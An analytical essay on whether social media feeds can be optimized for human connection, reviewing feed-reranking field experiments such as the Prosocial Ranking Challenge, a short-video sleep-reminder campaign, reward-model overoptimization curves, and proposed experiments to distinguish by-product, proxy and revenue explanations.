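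Three-quarters of the participants also said they had gained respect for the others. They had spent the fifteen minutes working out what a chatbot should say, so the respect seems to have come as a by-product, as Elster would expect. The organizers measured it afterwards, apparently without spoiling it. But the participants never met, and it is easy to say that one respects strangers.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this approach from single AI systems to the companies and markets around them. They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender, then a count of daily users in the company, then quarterly revenue in the market. A better questionnaire corrects only the first step. They therefore suggest intermediaries that would bargain on behalf of large groups of consumers and pay companies according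 to how much each customer's life had improved by that customer's own standards.

This would reward companies financially for fostering connection, provided the measure was sound. But tying payment to a measure also gives companies more reason to distort it. An app that earned money whenever a user reported closer friendships could earn more by coaching its users on how to answer. Edelman and colleagues list how to measure social connection in a way that resists manipulation as an open question. They also say that the general approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

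### Measuring conditions instead of connection

These methods answer part of Nguyen's complaint about metrics, because the people affected have a say in the definition and can change it when it stops fitting. But anyone not on the panel still receives someone else's definition, and a single global panel would give everyone the same one. Nguyen's idea of pursuing some values at a smaller scale suggests separate panels for separate communities, so that a beekeeping group could decide what it wants from its own feed.

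None of this answers the by-product argument. A panel of 150 thoughtful people could vote to reward supportive messages and still end up with the app with the streak. The open process that Stray recommends could make matters worse by telling everyone which replies raise a post's ranking. A panel could limit the damage by publishing the survey questions and overall results but not the scores of individual posts, though creators could still guess a good deal from which posts rank highly.

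Deliberation helps more if the panel targets the conditions that make connection more likely, rather than connection itself. A platform controls some of these conditions. It can measure whether users see important news from the people they have named as close, whether the same few members of a large group keep running into each other, and whether people learn that an old friend is in town. The host who seated the nurse beside the engineer was also arranging conditions. Raising these measures gives nobody a reason to send a message for the sake of a score, which was the main problem with the streak.

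Some conditions also have a natural maximum. Once every user sees all the important news from the twenty people they have named, the measure reaches 100% and the ranker can't raise it further, whereas a count of comments has no such limit. If harm comes mainly from optimizing an incomplete metric too far, a measure with a maximum is safer than one without.

Measures of conditions are still proxies, and a company can game them. It could reach 100% by classifying very few posts as important, or pester users to name more friends. The same condition can also have opposite effects. For example, repeated meetings help two shy people become friends but also help a bully find a victim. Only evidence about connection itself can show which effect is more common. A sensible design would therefore rank posts by conditions, ask a sample of users about connection, and let a panel revise the list of conditions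 when users' answers don't match the measured conditions.

If people reported more connection under this design and the increase lasted, defenders of the in-principle view could reply that the platform had optimized the circumstances for connection rather than connection itself. That reply would protect the argument about by-products but give up most of the practical conclusion, because a proxy for connection would have worked.

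They would have a better case if the panel began choosing conditions just to raise the survey results, because the platform would then be optimizing the state indirectly. The pressure would be weaker than in an automated search, since a panel meets rarely and can reject a feature like the streak even when it raises the numbers. Whether weaker pressure is enough depends on how people respond to a changed feed, which the panel can't settle by deliberating.

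## Field experiments with changed feed rankings

Researchers can test how people respond to a changed feed without a platform's help. University teams have recently done this by altering what volunteers' browsers display and by building feeds for a network that lets outsiders do so. These teams earn nothing when people scroll for longer, so if one of their rankings performs poorly, the pursuit of revenue is unlikely to be the reason. But most of the teams aimed to reduce political hostility, and a feed can become less hostile without bringing anyone closer together.

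### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments. The team held a competition for new ranking algorithms, picked three entries with the help of academic judges, and added two that it chose itself. Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the team's server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The control group's posts went to the same server and came back in their original order, so everyone had the same delay.

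The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The extension randomly assigned each person to the control group or one of the five rankers. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election, though three of the rankers did not start until October.

The table gives each ranker's effect in standard deviations. A negative number means less polarization in the third column and worse experiences on the platforms in the fourth. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

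| Ranker | What it did | Polarization index | Neely index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
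| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The polarization index measures the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. It combines warmth ratings from 0 to 100 degrees with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. Across all five rankers, the warmth gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, which is not statistically significant on its own. Stray and colleagues compare this to two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization, which makes a small change sound large. The average gap was about 40 degrees, so the rankers closed less than 4% of it.

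The rankers' individual results do not match their designs very well. Add News, the only ranker meant to increase people's knowledge of the news, had no detectable effect on that knowledge but had the largest estimated effect on polarization. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to the bridging rule, had the smallest. But the differences between rankers are too small to say which was best. Diverse Approval was also a weak test of bridging, because it relied on a language model's guesses about what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, and the team did not systematically check those guesses against real people's answers.

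Several limits probably made the effects smaller than they would be on a platform that adopted one of these rankers. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. It recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes of use a day across the three platforms, while half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media overall. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, in January 2025, though the rankers do not seem to have affected who dropped out.

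The experiment also had no effect on what creators post, because it altered only a few thousand feeds, too few for any creator to notice. Stray and colleagues expect a real launch to have a larger effect, as politicians and journalists would write more constructively to reach more people. They may, but creators could also learn to score well with the ranking software without being constructive. The team had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments, a flaw much like that of Facebook's MSI formula. Ranking by that classifier would have given people a reason to write longer comments, whether or not they had anything nuanced to say.

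### Whether a ranking can reduce hostility

The polarization result is more credible because another team had already found something similar. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that altered the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 campaign. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how the team identified polarizing posts. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The team treated a post as polarizing if it expressed at least four.

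The experiment had two halves, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feed. In the other, it added polarizing posts that agreed with the participant's politics. The changes began after three days of normal use and lasted a week. The table compares each treated group with its controls.

| | Polarizing posts moved down | Polarizing posts added |
|---|---|---|
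| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to polarizing posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm and excitement while using the feed | No significant change | No significant change |

The effects ran in opposite directions in the two halves, which is good evidence that the posts, rather than the experience of being in a study, caused them. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their use of X. But the change in warmth is small for a 91% cut, and Piccardi and colleagues enrolled only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. People who see less political content would presumably change less.

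These results support one claim of the poor-proxy view, that a better signal produces a better feed. According to Stray and colleagues, earlier experiments with Meta found no effect on polarization when they switched people to a chronological feed, hid reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. Those changes did not depend on the content of posts. The newer rankers used that content, which Facebook's 2018 formula did not, and they changed people's attitudes slightly.

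A third team built its own feeds for Bluesky, so it could choose the whole ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment, which William Brady led. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American Bluesky users each saw one of three feeds: a chronological one, one ranked by predicted engagement, or one that reduced the influence of extreme users who post a lot. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed showed people roughly 37% more outrage and politics before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

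Brady's team had no advertising to sell, yet its engagement feed still amplified outrage. Revenue therefore cannot fully explain such failures, though it may explain why companies rank feeds by engagement. The result fits the version of the poor-proxy view that blames crude measures, but it also fits the idea that any incomplete proxy will fail when a system optimizes it hard.

The feed that reduced the influence of extreme users showed people less toxic content and less outrage than the engagement feed. How impressive this is depends on how the feed worked, and descriptions from the same university differ. Northwestern University reports that the design made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the algorithm made no judgments about content and only reduced the influence of accounts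 that engagement ranking amplifies. If the first description is right, the result is unsurprising, because the feed was built to show fewer toxic posts. The result would be more interesting if the second is right, because limiting a few accounts would have reduced toxicity and outrage without a classifier that creators could game.

The remaining academic experiment is much further from ordinary social media. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports on a study led by Jason Burton. In the study, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted up or down on 72 short posts about six political and social topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics, read a feed of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. Burton's team chose the posts in five ways, including at random,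 by total engagement, and by approval from both liberals and conservatives, which is called bridging. The bridging feed brought the two sides closer together on some topics. Another feed, designed to make the group's beliefs more accurate, did so.

The feed that left people most polarized and least accurate is a problem for proposals to rank by endorsement, because it consisted of posts that people on the reader's own political side had approved of. The University of Copenhagen calls this feed "personalized engagement". Readers also rated its posts as more insightful, which shows that people can sincerely approve of a feed that makes their beliefs less accurate. The approval came from quick votes on single posts, so questions that allow more reflection might do better. Participants also saw only three posts each, and on a real platform they could have looked elsewhere.

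### Whether less hostility brings more connection

Of the five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, four were designed to reduce polarization and one to inform people. None was designed to increase connection, but the surveys included questions about it, so the experiment is the best available check on whether a less polarizing feed also helps people matter to each other.

The team publicly registered its plans before the experiment, which makes it harder for researchers to pick out convenient results afterwards. The plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), listed "meaningful connection on platforms" and "experiences on platforms" among its ten primary outcomes. The connection outcome combined a question about whether people had experienced a meaningful connection in the past two weeks with one about whether something had affected them negatively, so it did not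 measure connection alone.

The published paper merges the two outcomes into a single index built from all four Neely questions. Stray and colleagues disclose the change and give a reasonable justification, which is that the questions come from the same survey. But neither the paper nor its supplement reports a separate result for connection, although the team asked about it on all three platforms.

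The fall of 0.038 standard deviations in the index therefore does not show what happened to connection. If the four answers were unrelated and equally weighted, no change in connection and a decline of 0.025 in each of the other three answers would lower the index by about 0.038. So would an improvement of 0.05 in connection and a decline of 0.042 in each of the others. The team already has the answers, so it could report the change in connection by adding one row to a table.

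The overall fall came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts that participants did not necessarily follow. Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts to make room, and some of the removed posts may have come from people the participants cared about. The team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests two other explanations: the team had little chance to test the rankers on users beforehand, and news about the other party may be depressing.

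The Add News ranker reduced polarization and made people's experiences worse, as might happen with any incomplete proxy that raises one good at the expense of another. But the ranker that moved bridging posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization by almost as much, with no significant effect on the Neely index. So reducing polarization need not make people's experiences worse.

The surveys also included the WHO-5, the World Health Organization's standard five-question measure of well-being, which asks people how often they have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days have been filled with things that interest them. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes an effect of more than about 0.04 in either direction unlikely. This is a fairly precise null result, but it applies to people who spent only a few minutes a day on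 the altered feeds. Someone who sees a friend more often because of a post might feel a benefit too small to detect here.

General trust in other people is closer to connection, and the paper reports that it rose by 1.7 points out of 100. However, on the questionnaire 0 meant "Most people can be trusted" and 100 meant "You can't be too careful", so a higher score shows more trust only if the team reversed the scale before the analysis. The supplement doesn't mention reversing it.

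The polarization result is weak evidence about closeness. About half the estimated change came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, although neither half is statistically significant alone. Someone who has come to think less of her own party's voters is less polarized by this measure, but she has not grown closer to anyone. Similarly, moving hostile posts down made participants in the experiment on X less angry and sad but no calmer, and these emotional differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. A feed may need to do more than remove what upsets people to give them something they value.

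The most encouraging result for users comes from Bluesky, where people whose feed reduced the influence of extreme users said after the election that they enjoyed the platform more than people on the engagement feed did. Neither university account gives the size of the difference. Enjoyment is also a poor proxy for connection, since a person can enjoy strangers' jokes without feeling connected to them.

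The researchers were not optimizing for connection, and nobody has reported whether it fell, so defenders of the in-principle view cannot cite the fall in the Neely index as a failure of a connection metric. They can fairly say that well-meaning researchers, free of commercial pressure, changed the feeds of thousands of people for months and have not shown that anyone felt closer to anyone else. Defenders of the poor-proxy view can reply that the researchers were aiming at something else, but then they cannot count the drop in polarization as evidence that a good metric of connection would work.

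### What the changes cost in use

The experiments suggest that the effect of better feeds on time spent varies by platform and by ranker. This matters because companies would have a strong reason to reject better feeds if they always drove people away. The abstract of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reports that participants spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The team does not know why X was different.

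These headline figures seem to describe only two of the five rankers. The supplement gives the same numbers, to within 0.001 minutes, for the two Uprank rankers alone. A likely cause is how the statistical model handles rankers that started on different dates. The table compares the headline figures with a simple average of the five rankers' separate results.

| Change in minutes a day | Headline figure | Simple average of the five rankers | Diverse Approval alone |
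|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 | −0.29 | +0.06 |
| Reddit | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| X | +0.32 | +0.13 | −0.51 |

The simple average is in the same direction but less striking. Diverse Approval reversed the pattern, with no clear effect on Facebook or Reddit and a sizable loss on X. The results therefore don't show that bridging avoids losses on every platform, or that every ranking that is more constructive would benefit X.

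The headline loss of time on Facebook is about a third of a minute a day, or nearly 7% of the roughly five and a half minutes participants spent there daily through the extension. Stray and colleagues call the effects on use small, but a manager at Facebook would probably see a 7% loss of time as a disaster, even on desktop computers alone. Meta's researchers thought a gain of 0.030% in sessions was worth reporting when they tested their question about returning. On X, the headline gain is about 11%, and a company would be as keen to get that as to avoid the loss on Facebook.

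The gain on X still matters for the argument about revenue, because if a ranker that reduces hostility can also increase use, the platform's existing formula was not the best one even for the platform's own purposes. Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between its profits and the public good. X, at least, may have kept a worse ranking out of habit or ignorance, as Facebook did out of caution with its angry reaction.

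The other field experiments found little loss of engagement, though they could have missed a modest one. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in time on X, daily visits, likes or reposts. People who saw fewer polarizing posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That gap could be due to chance, but a company would want to measure it more precisely. On Bluesky, posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly between the feeds. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or divisive posts. Most of that engagement comes from small groups, so a platform might be able to show such posts to fewer people without much effect on what the typical user does.

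The low cost of changing a feed's ranking weakens the claim that a company must choose between decent feeds and its income. This supports the poor-proxy view only in part, because the in-principle view does not depend on that claim. A feed ranked for connection could be cheap to run and popular with users and still produce only an imitation of friendship.

### When the recommender keeps learning

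The academic teams' rankers followed fixed rules, so apart from some manual adjustments, they ranked posts in January much as they had in October. Commercial recommenders learn continuously from what people watch. One company's attempt to encourage its users to go to bed shows what can happen when a well-meant change feeds into such a system.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyze an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran on its users in the spring of 2022. The company asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder,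 versus 2% of the second.

The campaign had the opposite of its stated effect. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boosted reminders, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. People who never opened the app at night showed no difference, which suggests that the reminders caused the increase.

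Luo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, so it had little chance to detect their interest. The reminders provided that chance. Users watched the celebrities, and the recommender began to show more celebrity entertainment and related material, such as games, anime and sports. On this account, the company had accidentally run a test that helped its recommender find more videos that would keep people up late.

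Good evidence supports part of this explanation. The categories that gained the most tended to be the ones that fans of celebrity videos already watched, and live broadcasts, which the feed's recommender does not control, gained nothing. But the changes to the feed look too small to explain everything. Celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommended videos to about 2.06% during the campaign, and games rose from 3.92% to 4.07%. The researchers think the software also got better at choosing videos within each category, which is plausible but harder to show. They cannot entirely rule out that a friendly message from a star made people fonder of the app.

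The poor-proxy view can easily explain why the campaign failed. The company added a few videos with a different purpose, but the recommender still chose videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, weighted according to the company's business goals. These were the wrong measures, and the recommender used the reminders to increase them. Sleep is one of Holton's examples of something people cannot get by trying, but the campaign's failure does not support the in-principle view, because it was not caused by viewers trying too hard to fall asleep.

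Revenue is harder to separate out here than in the academic experiments, because the platform profits from late-night viewing. The researchers describe the campaign as a public gesture of responsibility and a chance to study the ranking system. Nobody measured whether users slept less or felt worse, so the only evidence of harm is the extra viewing.

The case suggests that short tests of any metric can mislead, including tests of a metric for connection. A company that added reminders to call an old friend might find that its recommender had learned mainly which users respond to nostalgia and was showing them hours of videos from their school days. A one-week test that counted calls would not detect this.

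The academic experiments also have this problem to some degree. The extensions rearranged posts that the platforms had already selected, and the platforms' own systems presumably kept learning from what participants clicked. The effects that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured after several months may therefore partly reflect the platforms' response to the new rankings as well as the users'. But no system or creator in these experiments was learning to raise a score for connection, so the experiments don't test the in-principle view's best argument, which concerns exactly that kind of pressure.

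## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

To find out whether a metric of connection still works under that kind of pressure, researchers would have to optimize one hard and track people's friendships. A fall in connection would not settle the dispute by itself, because it would fit any of the three explanations discussed so far: *by-product* (optimization changes people's reasons for dealing with each other), *incomplete proxy* (the metric leaves something out) and *revenue* (the operator keeps only what protects its income).

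### Where the predictions differ

An experimenter can vary four things. The table gives the predicted effect of each on a held-out measure of connection, and an asterisk marks a prediction that only one of the three explanations makes.

| What varies | By-product | Incomplete proxy | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who profits | Connection falls either way | Connection falls either way | Connection falls only if the operator needs visits* |
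| How good the proxy is | The fall comes at about the same point* | A better proxy delays the fall | A better proxy helps if the operator keeps it |
| How hard the system optimizes | Connection rises, then falls | Connection rises, then falls | With no need for visits, connection rises and levels off* |
| Whether users know that connection is the target | Knowing reduces connection* | Little difference | Little difference |

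Changing only the owner would have no effect, because the same metric applied at the same strength ranks posts in the same order regardless of who owns the server. The experimenter has to vary the rule for deciding which changes to keep, so that some feeds drop any change that reduces visits and others ignore visits.

If the by-product explanation is right, a gentle ranking can increase connection at first because it mostly affects who meets whom. A better proxy doesn't postpone the later fall in connection, because people who learn what the system rewards can still act for the reward. If the obstacle were instead conceptual, in Holton's sense, a gentle ranking would increase connection only by luck.

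The incomplete-proxy column has no asterisks, so varying only one of the four things could not single out that explanation. Three results together would be evidence for it: connection falls even when nobody needs the visits, a better proxy delays the fall, and telling users about the target makes no difference.

### The template from language models

Researchers have already measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, software that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested how far a company can optimize such a proxy before the answers get worse. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices,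 picked the answers the proxies scored highest, and checked how the gold model scored them.

As the optimization got stronger, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would have produced anyway. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon the gains turn into losses. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the score began to fall. The team chose the formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted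 the results with up to 60,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar curve for training methods that have no separate reward model. It also reports that correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not prevent the decline. Fixing the most obvious fault in a metric of connection may likewise not be enough to save it.

In the experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the best gain that optimization could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of judgments used to train the proxy. If the gain is proportional to that square root, going from 600 judgments to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. A platform that collects more answers to the same survey question should therefore expect slow progress.

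All three studies used software in place of people, and the software's standards never changed. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold once a system actively manipulates its proxy. People who write posts for a living do this as soon as they learn which posts the feed ranks highly, so the decline could begin sooner there.

### A nonprofit feed under rising pressure

The first test would draw the same kind of curve for connection between people.

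1. A nonprofit whose funding doesn't depend on visits runs a feed for several hundred existing communities, such as choirs and tenants' associations. It assigns whole communities at random, since it can't change only one side of a friendship.
2. It builds two metrics. The crude one counts replies. The better one predicts how members would answer a question about whether an exchange left them feeling that they mattered to the other person.
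3. It optimizes each metric at several strengths. The weakest slightly reorders posts, and the strongest lets software search through rankings, notifications and new features for whatever raises the score. This continues for at least a year, so that people have time to adapt.
4. In some communities, the nonprofit also drops any change that reduces visits, as a company would.
5. A separate team collects the held-out measures: what members' friends say about the friendship, how often people meet offline, and who is still in touch a year later. The people tuning the feed don't see these results until the end.

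The nonprofit would need its own app or a network like Bluesky, because the browser extensions that academic teams have used would not be enough. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains that an extension can't run experiments that change the feeds of whole groups together, and can't easily reach posts that the platform has not already selected.

The delay in the last step matters because immediate ratings can miss what lasts. *The human advantage we're not leveraging* (Fisher) describes a 2026 study in which some people talked to a random peer and others to a supportive chatbot. Afterwards, 33% kept in touch with their human partner, while 14% kept using the chatbot. *Inefficient Social Disconnection* (Anders and Pallais, 2025) shows that such outcomes are practical to measure. In a four-week trivia competition, teammates who had not been friends before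 were 20 percentage points more likely to become friends when mutual friends organized the teams.

The next table shows the curves expected under each explanation when nobody needs the visits. The incomplete-proxy columns use Gao's formula with α = 1, and with β = 0.25 for the crude metric and 0.125 for the better one. The last two columns are invented to illustrate the shapes.

| Strength of optimization (d) | Incomplete proxy, crude metric | Incomplete proxy, better metric | By-product, better metric | Revenue, better metric |
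|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | −3.0 | 1.5 | −3.6 | 2.2 |

Stopping the experiment at a strength of 4 would make it impossible to tell the incomplete-proxy explanation from the revenue one, because connection would have risen equally under both with the better metric. The nonprofit therefore has to continue past the point where the metric seems to have succeeded. That could damage real friendships, so an independent board, like those that monitor drug trials, should watch the held-out measures and stop the experiment in any community where they fall far below their starting level.

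A flattening curve is less serious than a falling one. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy's only flaw is well-behaved random error, the true score should keep rising, though more slowly than the proxy score. A fall therefore means the proxy has some other flaw, or people have changed in response to it.

### Introductions with and without an explanation

To separate those two possibilities, a second experiment would keep the optimization the same and change only what people know about it. Software trained to produce friendships picks pairs of strangers in, say, a large university, and an organizer approves each pair. Each pair then gets one of four introductions, chosen at random:

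- "Here is another student."
- "An organizer thought you two would get on."
- "Our software predicts that you two will become friends."
- The same prediction, with a notice that the software will score their messages to see whether it was right.

A year later, the researchers ask which pairs are still in touch. Because the software chose every pair, any difference must come from the introductions. If the by-product explanation is right, pairs who know that software matched them to become friends should be less likely to still be in touch than pairs given the organizer's introduction, and pairs who know about the scoring should be the least likely.

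The organizer's introduction is there because a prediction of friendship also raises hopes, which can help. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) describes how the dating site OkCupid told pairs with a true match score of 30% that they were a 90% match. According to the American Mathematical Society's blog, a first message between such people normally led to a conversation of four or more messages about 10% of the time. With the false score, the figure was 17%. Refinery29 (2014) reports a figure of 16% for good matches who believed they were bad ones. A four-message conversation indicates only engagement, but the result shows that hearing an algorithm's verdict can encourage people rather than put them off.

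A 1997 laboratory experiment comes even closer to this test. In *The experimental generation of interpersonal closeness*, Aron et al. found that pairs who spent 45 minutes on tasks involving increasingly personal disclosure felt closer afterwards than pairs who made small talk. Making closeness an explicit goal had no significant effect, although the samples were large enough to detect one of reasonable size. This counts against the idea that people can't become close when they know closeness is the goal.

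Monitoring closeness, however, may reduce it. Discover's *Are we in love yet* describes a later experiment based on the same procedure, in which students who rated their closeness every five minutes ended up feeling less close. This seems to match the happiness studies, where wanting happiness was mostly harmless but monitoring it was not. The effect may not last beyond a first conversation, but it suggests that the notice about scoring would do more harm than the prediction.

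### Supportive messages labeled as AI-written

Psychologists have run many experiments in which people read the same words but believe different things about who or what wrote them. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), participants described an emotional situation and read a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, participants found replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them.

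The first study found a difference of 0.34 standard deviations in perceived empathy. If ratings follow bell curves, someone who believes the author is human will give a higher rating than someone who doesn't about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a different AI model and 272 people, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

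Other results are less consistent:

- In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI. But AI messages also tended to be better written, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that with accurate labels, AI and human replies came out equal.
- Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, measured closeness itself, and found that AI had this advantage only under a human label.
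- Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found no significant effect of the label among 641 people who rated relationship advice. In a second experiment with 500 people and a more prominent label, AI-labeled advice scored 0.26 standard deviations lower on quality and 0.21 lower on emotional empathy. These people were judging advice meant for somebody else, so they had less reason to care who wrote it.
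- Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found a benefit. In experiments on minor upsets such as rude remarks, people who got support from an AI worried less about being judged, and this improved their well-being.

People often care whether somebody meant the words they are reading. This supports the premise behind Stocker's hospital visit, but it applies to an optimized feed only by analogy. Readers who see an AI label learn that no person was thinking of them, whereas people introduced by an optimized feed still meet a real person, who may come to care about them. The studies also mostly cover single exchanges between strangers, which participants rated immediately.

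Rubin and colleagues report a finding closer to the case of the friend with a streak. People who suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found the reply less empathic. Zhao did not find a significant effect, though with a much smaller sample. A better experiment would use real messages between friends, some of them prompted by an app, and randomly vary whether recipients learn about the prompt. If recipients value prompted messages much less once they know, an app that hides its prompts is benefiting because recipients assume a concern that the sender may not have felt.

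### A fixed metric against one that users revise

A third experiment would test whether a metric lasts longer if people can repair it. All the communities start with the same metric and the same strength of optimization, and the researchers assign them to three arms:

1. The metric stays fixed for two years.
2. Every three months, the researchers collect fresh answers to the original survey question and retrain the software on them.
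3. Every three months, a panel of users also reviews what has gone wrong and can change the question, the weights or the list of things the system counts.

The second arm is necessary because fresh data may help even if the panel's ideas don't. Gao and colleagues calculate the possible benefit for reinforcement learning, a training method with a slightly different curve. If a company splits the same total amount of optimization into *k* rounds and trains a new proxy before each, then

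gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10, a single round ends at −1.5, which is worse than no optimization, while four rounds end at 5.4. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment, and assume that each new proxy is as good as the first and that the results of the rounds can be added together. Using a new proxy in each round also can't fix a poor question.

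If incomplete proxies are the problem, the users' panel should do best, because its members can add what the metric leaves out. If the by-product explanation is right, revision should help little and might hurt, because everyone can learn from a public discussion what the system rewards. If revenue is the whole problem, a good metric should do well in all three arms. The researchers should exclude the panel members from the comparison, because people who spend days deliberating together may become friends whatever they decide about the feed.

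### How many people the tests need

For a simple comparison of two groups, the usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

where δ is the difference in standard deviations.

| Difference to detect (δ) | People per group | A comparable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 136 | The AI label in Rubin's first study |
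| 0.10 | about 1,600 | |
| 0.03 | about 17,400 | Roughly the polarization result in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge |

The experiment with introductions would be the cheapest to run. About 100 pairs per group would be enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points between two introductions in the share of pairs who become friends. With 1,600 pairs per group, even a null result would be informative, because the margin of error on a closeness scale would be about 0.07 standard deviations, far smaller than the label effect in Rubin's first study.

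The nonprofit feed experiment would need far more people. It mainly tests whether a better proxy delays the fall, which means comparing one difference with another. That takes four groups, each twice as large as in a simple comparison, or about 12,600 people in total to detect a difference of 0.1. Members of a community also influence each other, so each adds less information than an unconnected person would. With communities of 100 and a correlation of 0.02 between members, the total triples to about 37,000. Surveying people at the start could halve this if their first and last answers correlated at about 0.7.

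Even then, about 19,000 people must answer the final survey. Stray and colleagues got 16,823 answers to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. At that rate, the nonprofit would have to start with about 86,000 people. A large platform could easily recruit that many people, but a university would struggle.

### What each side could still explain away

If connection rose under strong optimization and stayed up, defenders of the in-principle view could say that the optimization was not strong enough, or that the feed improved only the circumstances in which people meet. They could also say that friendships that begin in software are lesser ones, whatever the friends report. That last reply would be hard to defend if the friends were still helping each other move house a year later.

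If connection falls instead, defenders of the poor-proxy view can always say the metric was not good enough. Those who blame revenue could argue that the nonprofit's staff learned their habits at commercial platforms, or that its users spent the rest of the day on commercial feeds.

Both sides can limit these excuses by agreeing on the terms in advance. They might decide, for example, that a metric counts as good if it predicts friends' reports with a correlation of at least 0.5 before anyone optimizes it. Neither side could then easily call a metric that met this standard crude after the experiment. They should also agree on the strongest optimization to test, the length of the experiment and the held-out measures.

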